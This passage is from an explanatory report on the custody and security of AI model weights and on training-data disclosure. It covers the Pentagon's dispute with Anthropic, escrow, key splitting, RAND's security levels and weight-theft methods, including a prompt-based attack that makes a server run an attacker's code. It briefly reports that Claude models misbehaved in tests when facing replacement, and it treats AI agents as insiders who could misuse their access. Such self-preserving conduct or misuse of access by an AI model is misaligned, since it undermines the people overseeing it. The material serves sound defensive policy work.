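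On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, which Hegseth had made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that a defence system that relied on Claude might therefore fail to act when needed. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American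 company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

The judges also drew different conclusions from similar events. The majority cited restrictions in Claude that had blocked tasks for government users. The California record contains one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Lin noted that an Anthropic executive had asked about one operation, but that the company took no action and told the department it had no objection.

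Both courts can be right about the technology. Anthropic can't access a model once it is deployed, but it decides what the model learns before delivery. Testing on arrival reduces the department's risk but doesn't remove it, because a model that only rarely refuses legitimate military requests could still pass. That risk exists with every supplier's model, and the government conceded in California that Claude is inherently no riskier than any other "black box" model.

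Training a model to refuse is also a crude way for a developer to enforce a limit on use. A model asked to match names with addresses may be unable to tell whether the list comes from a payroll or a surveillance programme. A customer with direct access to the weights could remove the refusals with further training, as researchers did with Llama 2.

A developer can make some uses harder inside a customer's network, but it cannot reliably detect or stop a breach of its terms. It can sue, but the evidence would be on a classified system. It can also withhold the next version, but that matters only if the customer still wants it. A government inspector with a security clearance could read the risk scores that Claude Gov already records and report breaches to both parties. Anthropic would then learn whether the department was keeping its promise, and the department would not have to ask permission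 during an operation.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that the company argues the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample. Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for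 it, but the appeals ruling does not bar other agencies from using Claude. Axios reported in August that the government was expected to appeal the California decision.

Other developers face the same question. In January, Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Mondaq describes proposed terms that would give the government similar freedom to use all the AI tools it buys.

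### Escrow

A customer may worry instead that the developer will go out of business or withdraw the model. Escrow protects against this by having a neutral agent store a copy and release it only after an agreed event, such as the developer's insolvency. Software companies have long used escrow for source code.

For a model, the developer would deposit the weights together with the code and instructions needed to run them. The agent would check that the deposit works and record its fingerprint, a short number calculated from the deposited file. If anyone alters the file, the fingerprint changes. The developer would have to replace the deposit with each new version. If the customer claimed a release event had occurred, the agent would examine the evidence and either hand over the copy or wait for an arbitrator to decide.

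Escrow gives thieves another target, and a firm that is good at storing source code may be unable to keep out a foreign intelligence service. The customer also needs suitable chips and staff to use the weights it receives. For a dangerous model, the escrow agent could instead release the weights to a second hosting company, which would restore the customer's access without giving it a copy.

### Splitting the key

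Someone who bribes or hacks a single escrow agent may get everything the agent holds. Under split custody, the owner encrypts the weights and divides the decryption key among several parties, so no single party can unlock them. The standard method is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Suppose the key is 7 and any three of five custodians should be able to recover it. The owner chooses a quadratic formula that starts with the key and picks the other two coefficients at random, for example

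f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x².

All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Custodian number x receives f(x) as a share.

| Custodian (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 3x + 2x² | 12 | 21 | 34 | 51 | 72 |
| Share (modulo 11) | 1 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 6 |

Three points determine a quadratic, so any three custodians can work out f(0), which is the key. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 calculate

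f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 3 − 30 + 1 = −26,

and adding 33, a multiple of 11, gives 7. Custodians 3, 4 and 5 need different multipliers but get the same answer:

f(0) = 10f(3) − 15f(4) + 6f(5) = 10 − 105 + 36 = −59,

and adding 66 gives 7.

Two custodians together learn nothing about the key. Custodians 1 and 2 can reduce the first formula to f(0) = f(3) − 27, but f(3) could be any number from 0 to 10, and each gives a different key. A key with only 11 possible values is easy to guess, so real systems use numbers dozens of digits long.

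A split key protects only stored weights. To run the model, three custodians must combine their shares, and a computer must decrypt the weights into its memory. Whoever controls that computer could copy the weights and use them later without the custodians. Confidential computing, which keeps a chip's memory encrypted while the chip is running, can reduce this risk. Alternatively, each party could hold different layers of the model and pass intermediate results to the next. Nobody would then have the whole model, but every answer would depend on all the parties staying connected. Key splitting therefore works best for copies that rarely run, such as backups and retired models.

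### Retired and orphaned weights

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the attachment some users feel to particular models, the research value of old models and the possibility that models have morally relevant interests. It also noted that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

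Storing the files is cheap, but a preserved model is useful only if someone also keeps compatible hardware and the code to run it. Anthropic did not promise to keep every old model available to customers. Someone must also guard each copy for as long as it could do harm, which is probably longer for a model with dangerous biological knowledge than for one that is only good at hacking.

Anthropic's promise lasts only for the company's lifetime, so it could end when a custodian is most needed. If a developer becomes insolvent, a trustee generally has to raise money for its creditors, and the weights may be among the most valuable assets to sell. The highest bidder may have poor security. In the United States, bankruptcy law can let customers who license intellectual property keep their rights after a trustee rejects the licence. How well this works for weights is uncertain, partly because it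 is unsettled whether copyright covers them. If nobody buys the weights, they could remain on rented servers until the host stops receiving payment and reuses the disks. A developer can reduce these risks while it is still solvent by naming a successor custodian and paying for storage in advance.

When a whole company is sold, its contracts usually stay in force, but the new owner can drop any promise that isn't legally binding. Customers and governments that care about preservation or security should therefore have those duties written into contracts that also bind any buyer.

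### Joint and international custody

Some proposals would end individual companies' control of the most advanced models. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Joint custody could be narrower. For instance, five governments could each hold one share of the key to a model that a company had built.

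One argument for sharing custody is that a government has less reason to sabotage a model it jointly holds. Thiergart warns that rival countries will have a growing incentive to sabotage each other's models as AI takes over more of AI research.

But adding partners also adds people who could steal the model. Thiergart considers American security clearances too slow for AI companies and thinks that strict limits on sharing information internally would reduce their productivity too much. An international project would have to clear staff from countries that spy on one another. Key splitting wouldn't protect the methods used to build the model, which she says can be as short as a few lines of code.

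Another common objection is deadlock. As an invented example, suppose each custodian has a 10 percent chance of losing its share to the same thief and a 20 percent chance of refusing to cooperate when the others need it, and that all these events are independent.

| Shares needed | Chance that the thief gets enough shares | Chance that too few custodians cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 20% |
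| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

Requiring the shares of any three of five members to run the model does better than a single custodian on both counts, whereas giving every member a veto makes deadlock likely. The weak assumption is that the members are independent. If all five store their shares with the same software, one flaw could expose them all. If three are close allies, they can run the model without the other two, who may then see little point in joining.

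Critics also worry about concentrated power, since an institution with the world's only frontier model could become more powerful than any present company. Supporters can reply that a consortium needs several governments to agree, while a company or a single state does not. That reply is fair if the members check one another. But if one member hosts the running model, it could ignore the agreed rules, much as a customer could ignore Anthropic's usage policy, and the others might not find out. It would be easier to start with retired models, because their weights can stay encrypted nearly all the time.

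## Security requirements for whoever holds the weights

A promise to protect the weights means little until the parties specify which attackers the custodian must keep out. Good passwords and locked doors may stop a hobbyist, but a foreign intelligence service can bribe employees or tamper with equipment before it is delivered. The American research organisation RAND (2024) proposed five security levels for model weights, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker than the last.

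### How someone could steal the weights

RAND identified 38 methods of attack in nine categories. Attackers have already used the great majority of them against real computer systems.

| Category | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a software flaw that its maker has not yet found |
| Compromising logins | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
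| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Hiding a backdoor in an encryption product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, poorly protected copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Sending a prompt that makes the server run the attacker's code |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Reading a computer's electromagnetic emissions |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device, or an armed break-in |
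| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with code that the developer builds into its own |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee, or training a spy to get hired |

One of the AI-specific methods is distillation, which needs no theft of the file.

Strong defences in one category do not make up for weak ones in another. A developer with excellent software defences can still lose its weights to an employee who takes a bribe, and that employee may not know who is paying. RAND points out that a spy can pose as anyone, so an employee who thinks the company is too secretive might be approached by a spy posing as a transparency campaigner. Some attacks are also cheap. A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180.

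If a developer guards its copy of the weights well and a hosting company guards another badly, a rational thief will target the host. A security level therefore protects the weights only if every custodian meets it.

### From hobbyists to the most capable states

SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack whatever is easiest. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. SL4 is meant to defend against the standard operations of leading state agencies, and the top countries can run more than 100 of these a year. SL5 is meant to defend against the handful of operations that the most capable states make their top priority. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

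| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | A few centrally managed locations, on dedicated machines | Isolated storage | A completely separate network, except for production use |
| How data gets out | Through restricted software, or within a quota | Through specialised hardware that limits the rate | Through very few, strictly limited connections |
| Hardware | From reputable suppliers | Confidential computing, when available | Formal proof that key components work as designed |
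| People | Background checks and an insider threat programme | Occasional integrity tests of employees; vetting of investors | Supervision of everyone who has physical access |
| Independent layers of security | 2 | 4 | 8 |

At SL3, a developer can rely on carefully reviewed software. At SL4, it has to assume that state attackers know of many unpublished software flaws, so hardware must enforce the most important limits. At SL5, it also has to put security ahead of keeping the service running. For instance, if an urgent fault develops on the isolated network, engineers cannot plug in an outside device to diagnose it.

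These levels come from expert judgement, not measured success rates. RAND interviewed 32 people, mostly from government, the security industry and AI companies. It asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack method was for each class of attacker against an average technology company with basic security. It then showed the experts its draft scores, held workshops to debate them, and chose final scores roughly in the middle of the experts' views. Most experts commented on only a minority of methods. RAND generally put a defence at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the method it blocks, and adjusted the lists after more consultation.

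The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about how to stop states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Public evidence can't settle this because some attacks are never discovered, and RAND expects this to make states look less capable than they are. SL1 and SL2 are therefore a fairly reliable checklist, but SL4 and SL5 are better treated as informed proposals.

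### Preparing for SL5 years in advance

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the highest security level (SL5), for a non-profit task force whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The March 2026 draft adds 43 controls to an existing US government catalogue of security measures, in 10 families such as access control and supply chain risk. The task force wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

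The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. To defend against this attacker, it requires a network with no connection to the outside world. Software can access the weights directly only in "weight enclaves" within this network. Developers must test and sign all code before it runs in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively.

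This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare. The rooms need soundproofing, shielding against radio signals, and walls, floors and ceilings without gaps, all of which are much easier to build in than to add later. Chip designers have to include security features before they send a design for manufacture, so a developer must ask for these features long before it buys the chips. A company that waits until it has trained a dangerous model will therefore be too late, though starting now, like buying insurance, could mean spending a great deal on protection it never needs.

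Each enclave must be in a single facility, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted disks. This could change how companies train models. Companies that spread one training run over several data centres exchange updates between them throughout the run, and sending those updates by courier might be impossible. The rule would be unnecessary if encrypted long-distance links could be made safe enough against a state, but Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether they ever could.

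### Fewer copies and fewer people with access

At SL2, researchers may still copy the weights from one company server to another, but SL3 ends this. The suggested maximums at SL3 are 20 people who can make copies, 50 who can work directly with the weights in an isolated room, and 100 who can run their own code on them with limited output. Some of RAND's experts wanted the number of people with access reduced to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

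Better software can reduce this conflict because most tasks do not require the file itself. A public chatbot only has to take in and return text. Researchers who fine-tune a model need to send it examples and corrections, but they don't need to read every weight. The software has to be strict, though, because a function that returns any single weight on request would let someone copy a trillion-weight model by calling it a trillion times. Many existing tools for debugging and studying a model's internals read the weights freely, so researchers would have to replace them or work in the isolated room.

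Two-person control means nobody can carry out a sensitive operation alone. SL3 requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code. The SL5 draft goes further and requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is in a protected area. Developers can enforce such rules technically, for example by splitting a decryption key.

Suppose each person with access has an independent 1 percent chance of working for a thief. With 20 people, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent, but the chance that at least two do is only about 1.7 percent. With 100 people, the chance of at least two rises to about 26 percent. Two-person control therefore works best when few people have access, and it fails if two people working for a thief can choose each other as partners and nobody else reviews what they do.

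Background checks are meant to lower that 1 percent. SL3 includes checks on all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. Colleagues may also notice warning signs. RAND cites a US Defense Department report that in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. But a private company cannot investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues think developers may need government help to defend against the SL5 threat, and note that privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict monitoring. A developer's own AI agents now count as possible insiders too, because they work inside its systems and could misuse their access.

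### Capping the data that can leave

Weights are very large compared with most of the answers that a model gives. A developer can use this difference by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the file has size S and data can leave at rate r, stealing it over the network takes at least

T = S / r.

If outbound transfers are capped at 10 megabytes a second, stealing a 1-terabyte file takes about 28 hours. At 100 kilobytes a second, it takes about 116 days. In that time the developer might notice the theft, and the model would lose some of its value.

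A thief may not need the whole weight file. RAND notes that models often work well with only 4 bits per weight, so a thief could compress a 16-bit model to a quarter of its size before sending it out. Many models also consist of specialised sub-networks, and one part might be dangerous by itself. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size of a model is at most a tenth of the file.

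| What the thief takes from a 1-terabyte model | Size | At 10 megabytes a second | At 100 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 gigabytes | 28 hours | 116 days |
| A 4-bit copy of 16-bit weights | 250 gigabytes | 7 hours | 29 days |
| The useful part, by RAND's assumption | 100 gigabytes | 3 hours | 12 days |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy | 62.5 gigabytes | 1.7 hours | 7 days |

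Fourfold compression is realistic, since many people already run compressed versions of open-weight models. It would let a thief take out a working copy under the slower cap in 29 days instead of 116.

RAND's example cap is much stricter than either rate in the table. It would let less than 1 percent of the model's size leave in a year. With the tenfold discount, that is 1 gigabyte a year for a 1-terabyte model, or an average of 32 bytes a second. A cap of 100 kilobytes a second lets out over 3,000 times as much.

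Personal quotas can also add up to more than a developer intends. RAND suggests that approved researchers might each take out 1 gigabyte a month. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to steal a terabyte. An attacker who controlled 50 such accounts, RAND's example of a maximum, would need 20 months to steal the full terabyte and two months to steal the useful part. The machine therefore needs a total limit as well as a limit for each person.

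Legitimate traffic makes the cap harder to set. If 100,000 people use a chatbot at once, and each receives 50 tokens a second at about 4 bytes per token, the service must send out 20 megabytes a second. A thief who could fill that connection with weights would have the whole terabyte in 14 hours. Ordinary traffic slows the thief down by using some of the capacity, but malicious software could also hide pieces of the weights in what look like normal answers.

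This may explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about caps. Some considered them an extremely useful safeguard with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The first view seems right for a research machine that produces short results, and the second is closer to the truth for a popular chatbot. The SL5 draft requires hardware to enforce the caps, so that hacked software can't raise them, but it sets no number. It also recommends reducing legitimate traffic, for instance by removing a model's written reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave.

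A cap on outbound traffic does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. It only slows theft over the network, so the developer still has to monitor the traffic. If the developer discovers the theft after 10 of the 116 days needed to copy the file, the thief has about 9 percent of it. RAND considers it unclear whether even 1 percent would be useful.

### Confidential computing and its limits

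Ordinary encryption protects stored weights but not weights in use. Confidential computing is meant to protect those too, by decrypting them only within hardware that whoever controls the server cannot read. In the form that the SL5 draft requires, it works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each AI chip.
2. When the chip starts, it records which software it has loaded and signs this record with a protected key. The signed record is the attestation.
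3. The owner of the weights checks the attestation and releases the weights only to a genuine chip running approved software.
4. The chip blocks the rest of the server from its memory, decrypts the weights and runs the model.
5. The chip encrypts the results before the server can read them.

Confidential computing is especially useful when the owner and the holder are different companies, because the holder can run the model without being able to read its weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use.

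In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial chips still fell short of what SL5 needs. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on the server's main processor, so a weakness in that processor could expose the weights. Vendors also do not claim that their commercial products withstand physical attacks, which is a serious gap if the weights' owner mainly fears the company that houses the chips.

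Approved software can also leak. An attacker who controls the server could run approved operations, each harmless alone, in an order that gradually reveals the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the chip accept only approved sequences of operations, or that developers combine the operations into larger programs and verify that these leak nothing. Either would make it harder for researchers to try something new. Even if everything works, attestation proves only which code is running, so approved code with an unnoticed flaw would still pass.

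### Know-how cannot go in a vault

A thief who fails to get the weights may still steal techniques for training better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. It reports that the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a rival that stole a year's worth of techniques could gain as much as if it had multiplied its computing power by about 2.8 (2^(12/8)), though it would gain less if other researchers had already published some of them.

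This knowledge is in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, so a developer cannot lock it up as one file. Caps on outbound data also do little to protect it, because a few lines of code can pass through even the strictest cap in seconds. Thiergart gives the example of a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack and propose five additional levels. Their main defence is compartmentalisation, giving each person only the part of the secret their work requires. The experts they consulted rated bribery, careless conversation and similar human weaknesses as highly feasible for every class of attacker to exploit, including amateurs. At the top two levels, a developer might have to restrict its researchers' travel, remote work and communication.

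That would slow research, because researchers often make progress by hearing about each other's work. A developer can choose different security levels for its weights and its know-how, such as level 4 for the weights and level 2 for the know-how. This makes sense if the main danger is criminals who want to run a finished model, but less sense if it is a state with its own chips and researchers, which could make good use of the know-how.

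### What developers have promised and what the law requires

RAND's security levels are guidance, and no one enforces them. A developer is bound only by its own promises, its contracts and the law. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo criticised the promises in two companies' 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI, in Nevo's reading, committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo had helped create the scale he was applying, as first author of RAND's 2024 report. SL2 still seems low for the models Google DeepMind described, because that level is not designed to stop insiders.

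Anthropic promised more in May 2025, when it introduced protections aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. These protections included limits on outbound data from the systems that held its weights. The main weakness of these promises is that all three companies can revise their frameworks.

| Source | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's framework, version 2.0 | SL2 for models that could help cause mass casualties | Company promise |
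| OpenAI's framework, version 2 | No concrete security measures, according to Nevo | Company promise |
| Anthropic's protections of May 2025 | Defence mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers | Company promise |
| EU AI Act | "Adequate" cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Law |
| EU code of practice | A security goal that covers insiders and non-state outsiders | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act |
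| California's SB 53 | A published framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | Law |
| SL5 Standard | Preparations for stopping top-priority state operations | Voluntary draft |

Neither law requires a particular RAND level. The EU code comes closest, because it covers insiders and non-state outsiders, roughly the attackers that SL3 should stop. SB 53 lets large developers choose their own security practices but requires them to follow the framework they publish. Their commitments are therefore enforceable while they remain in the framework. This could also encourage companies to promise less, because a vague commitment is harder to break.

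There is much less evidence about which levels developers have reached. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that some were much further behind. She stressed that none of this was public. Her estimate is useful because she works with these companies, but it is not an audit. The SL5 draft would let a company's chief security officer certify its facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether self-certification would mean much.

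A realistic attack would be a better test than a review of documents. At SL3, RAND already recommends hiring an elite outside team that can see the system's design and code. Nevo proposes that American intelligence and military cyber agencies attack important AI systems every quarter, using unpublished software flaws, physical break-ins and insider logins. A company could publish which class of attack it had withstood without describing its defences. An unsuccessful attack would not prove that the system was safe, but it would be stronger evidence than the company's own assessment.

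### The cost of stopping a state

One drawback of SL5 is slower research, because a researcher who wants to try a new idea directly on the weights must first get the code tested and signed. A job that now takes an afternoon could easily take days. Thiergart also doubts that leading engineers would agree to move to the remote places where many data centres are.

SL5 could also shut out customers, because the draft's network has no outside connections. Thiergart lists as an open question whether a developer could keep running a model for users at all. The draft is mainly written for a company that uses its best models internally to automate AI research. Strict security could therefore leave only developers with access to their most capable models, which would protect the public from thieves but not from the developer.

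Rich companies could meet SL5 most easily. Nevo estimates that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and small developers also have little influence over chip design. His proposal would reduce this advantage somewhat, because the government would own the facilities and run them with private partners. He also argues that companies will spend too little by themselves, because they suffer only part of the harm from a theft and because a company that spends heavily alone falls behind its competitors. These are good reasons for a common rule, but it should apply only to dangerous models. Otherwise it would burden small developers whose models don't need protection from states.

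Some people doubt that any amount of money would buy enough security. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and it lists successful attacks on American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme. But the attack on Iran only required getting a small program into the facility, whereas a thief has to get hundreds of gigabytes out. Isolation and caps on outbound data should therefore work better against the theft of weights than against sabotage or the theft of know-how, where the doubters have a much stronger case.

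A defence can be worth having without being perfect. SL5 means only that a system could plausibly stop most top-priority operations. Even a system that a determined state could break into might stop that state's routine operations, which are far more common. If a state can mount only a handful of top-priority operations, stealing the weights would mean giving up another target.

A better objection is that preventing a theft may keep a capability scarce for only a few months, since open-weight models have recently been about four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Spending tens of billions of dollars for that delay is hard to justify for an ordinary chatbot, but easier for an unreleased model far ahead of anything public, or for one whose developer would be in serious trouble if someone secretly altered it. SL3 is a more sensible minimum for other closed frontier models, since it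 addresses criminals and insiders without requiring a new kind of building.

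## Training data held by developers: disclosure, inspection, licensing and deletion

Most outsiders who care about training data want to know whether a developer used their work, to be paid for it, or to make the developer remove it. Security rules protect a developer's files from theft but don't address these concerns.

People often confuse disclosure, inspection, licensing and deletion of training data. Disclosure means publishing a description of the data. Inspection means letting an outsider search the data without taking a copy. A licence is a rights holder's permission to use the data on agreed terms. A deletion order requires the developer to destroy data it holds. None of these implies another. For example, a developer can accurately describe a dataset that it had no right to copy, and a publisher can license its archive without ever seeing what the developer does with it.

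### What developers must publish

The EU's AI Act requires every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format and requires different levels of detail depending on where the developer got the data.

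| Source of the data | What the EU summary must contain |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets | A name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether the developer has such licences, and for which media |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites the developer scraped | The crawlers' names, behaviour and dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content |
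| Users' data | Whether the developer trained on prompts or on data from its other products |
| Output of other AI models | The names of those models, if they are on the market |

Developers must also describe how they removed illegal content and respected copyright opt-outs. EU copyright law lets companies copy works for data mining unless the rights holder has opted out.

California's AB 2013 covers generative AI released since 1 January 2022 and offered to Californians, free or paid, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency* (2024). It requires developers to provide a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) counts 12 required disclosures, including the data's sources and owners and the number of data points. According to Conventus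 Law, developers must also disclose whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information, and when they collected it. California therefore requires more disclosure about ownership than the EU does, but the law does not define "high-level".

OpenAI and Anthropic complied with AB 2013, while xAI challenged it in court, according to the encyclopedia entry *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*. xAI argued that the law is too vague and threatens its trade secrets. Commentators at the Institute for Law & AI answered that its rivals' compliance weakens the trade-secret argument, because it suggests that a developer can satisfy the law without revealing anything sensitive. This is a good answer to xAI, but a statement too general to help a competitor probably won't tell authors much either.

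The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the summary rule since 2 August 2026, with the same maximum fines as for refusing an evaluation. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary, and they may leave gaps if finding the information would be a disproportionate burden. GPT-4 and other models at the centre of current lawsuits could therefore be among the last to get a summary.

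### What a reader can learn from a summary

A completed EU summary shows which big public collections a developer used and whether it trained on its customers' conversations. It should also reveal distillation, because a company that trained a model on Claude's answers and sells it in the EU has to name Claude. A company that got those answers through fake accounts may well leave Claude out, but it would risk a fine.

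Readers learn much less about quantity. Developers choose one of three size bands, and the middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of text come to about 10 billion tokens at four bytes per token, so GPT-2 would be in the same band as a model trained on 1,000 times as much text.

An author usually can't find out whether a particular book or article is in the training data. A developer that scraped a million websites must list only the top 100,000, so a local newspaper ranked 150,000th will not appear, even if the developer copied every article. A national newspaper could be missing too, if the developer got the newspaper's pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. The developer then names Common Crawl as a public dataset and does not have to list the sites in it. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights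 holders on request whether they scraped a site. The AI Office does not check for individual works when it enforces the rule.

### Searching the data under a court order

A lawsuit can help an author get access to training data. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers followed. When the publishers asked which of their articles OpenAI had trained on, OpenAI replied that it could not easily find specific articles in several hundred terabytes of text and invited them to search the data themselves.

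OpenAI had set similar terms for a group of authors. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) reports that they could search the data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection. For data that Microsoft held from the later stages of training OpenAI's models, the publishers agreed a more detailed procedure, which a judge approved in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025). It works as follows:

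1. The publishers give five days' notice of an inspection and name each new visitor five business days ahead. Visitors must qualify under the court's strictest confidentiality category, "attorneys' eyes only", and sign a non-disclosure agreement.
2. Visitors show photo identification, sign a log, and leave phones, cameras and drives outside the room.
3. They search the data on a secured laptop. If they need other software, they supply it seven days in advance, and Microsoft may not unreasonably refuse it.
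4. They take notes on a separate computer. They may record file names and the number of matches, but may not copy the data itself.
5. Microsoft may watch from outside the room, but only to make sure that nobody copies or transmits data.
6. To quote a passage in court, visitors save it in a special folder. Microsoft has seven business days to supply it or object, and a judge settles any dispute that the two sides cannot.

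These rules protect the data well, because an expert can leave with a count of matching articles but not with the articles themselves. They also slow the work, because an expert who needs another program may have to wait a week for it.

The searches at OpenAI went badly from the start. In a joint letter to the judge in November 2024, the news publishers suing OpenAI complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They said they had spent 27 person-days searching and had found millions of their works, but did not know how many more there were. OpenAI answered in the same letter that the publishers' consultants had overwhelmed the system with badly formed searches and requested software that does not exist. The publishers also wanted OpenAI to admit or deny using each of nearly 20 million works, which OpenAI counted as almost 500 million separate requests.

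On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' search data on one of two virtual machines. By then the publishers and their experts had spent over 150 hours searching, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential* (2024). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the Times had asked for a change to the machine, which wiped the folders on a temporary drive where the publishers should not have been saving results. It adds that no actual data was lost and that the Times only had to rerun its searches. Even on that account, the publishers had to repeat work because the company they were suing controlled the machine.

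In July 2026, the publishers accused OpenAI of hiding its ability to search its training datasets and asked the court to penalise the company (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI had told the judge in September 2024 that it did not "currently have tools to search" the datasets efficiently. The publishers claim that an OpenAI witness contradicted this in April 2026, and that the company had been searching for their content since before the first of them sued. If this is true, OpenAI could have spared everyone much of the work in San Francisco, but outsiders cannot check the claim because the public version of the filing omits most of the testimony.

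The publishers also wanted records of ChatGPT's answers, to see how often it repeats their articles. In December 2025, OpenAI handed over a sample of 20 million conversations with more than 19 billion redactions, which Judge Ona Wang called unusable. It supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. In March, Wang ordered it to produce 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). OpenAI objects that handing over conversations invades the privacy of users uninvolved in the case. That concern is reasonable for chat logs, since a conversation can identify someone even without a name, but it is a much weaker reason to keep the publishers from searching for their own articles in the training data.

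Sometimes a court orders a developer to hand over its training data. In the authors' case against OpenAI, the company argued that a 20,000-word limit was a reasonable compromise, but the court ordered it to produce a complete dataset under a sealed security protocol (Debevoise, *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up*, 2025). The authors' experts can then run whatever searches they like. A judge could instead appoint a neutral expert to search the developer's machines for a list of works and report the number of matches to both sides. The plaintiffs would not depend on the developer's technical support, and the data would stay on the developer's machines.

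Anyone can search a fully open dataset without a protocol, using any software, and publish the results for others to check by repeating the search. But an author who does not find their work in the dataset still has to trust that the developer trained on nothing else. Publishing the data would also spread more copies of the works whose owners are complaining. Open datasets are therefore excellent for research and for material that people may freely share, but poor for settling copyright disputes.

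### Licences and what they are worth

A licence can set in advance who may use the data, for how long, for what purpose and at what price. The purpose matters most, because an "AI licence" can cover training, retrieval or both. In retrieval, a hosted model fetches an article when a user asks a question, then quotes or summarises it.

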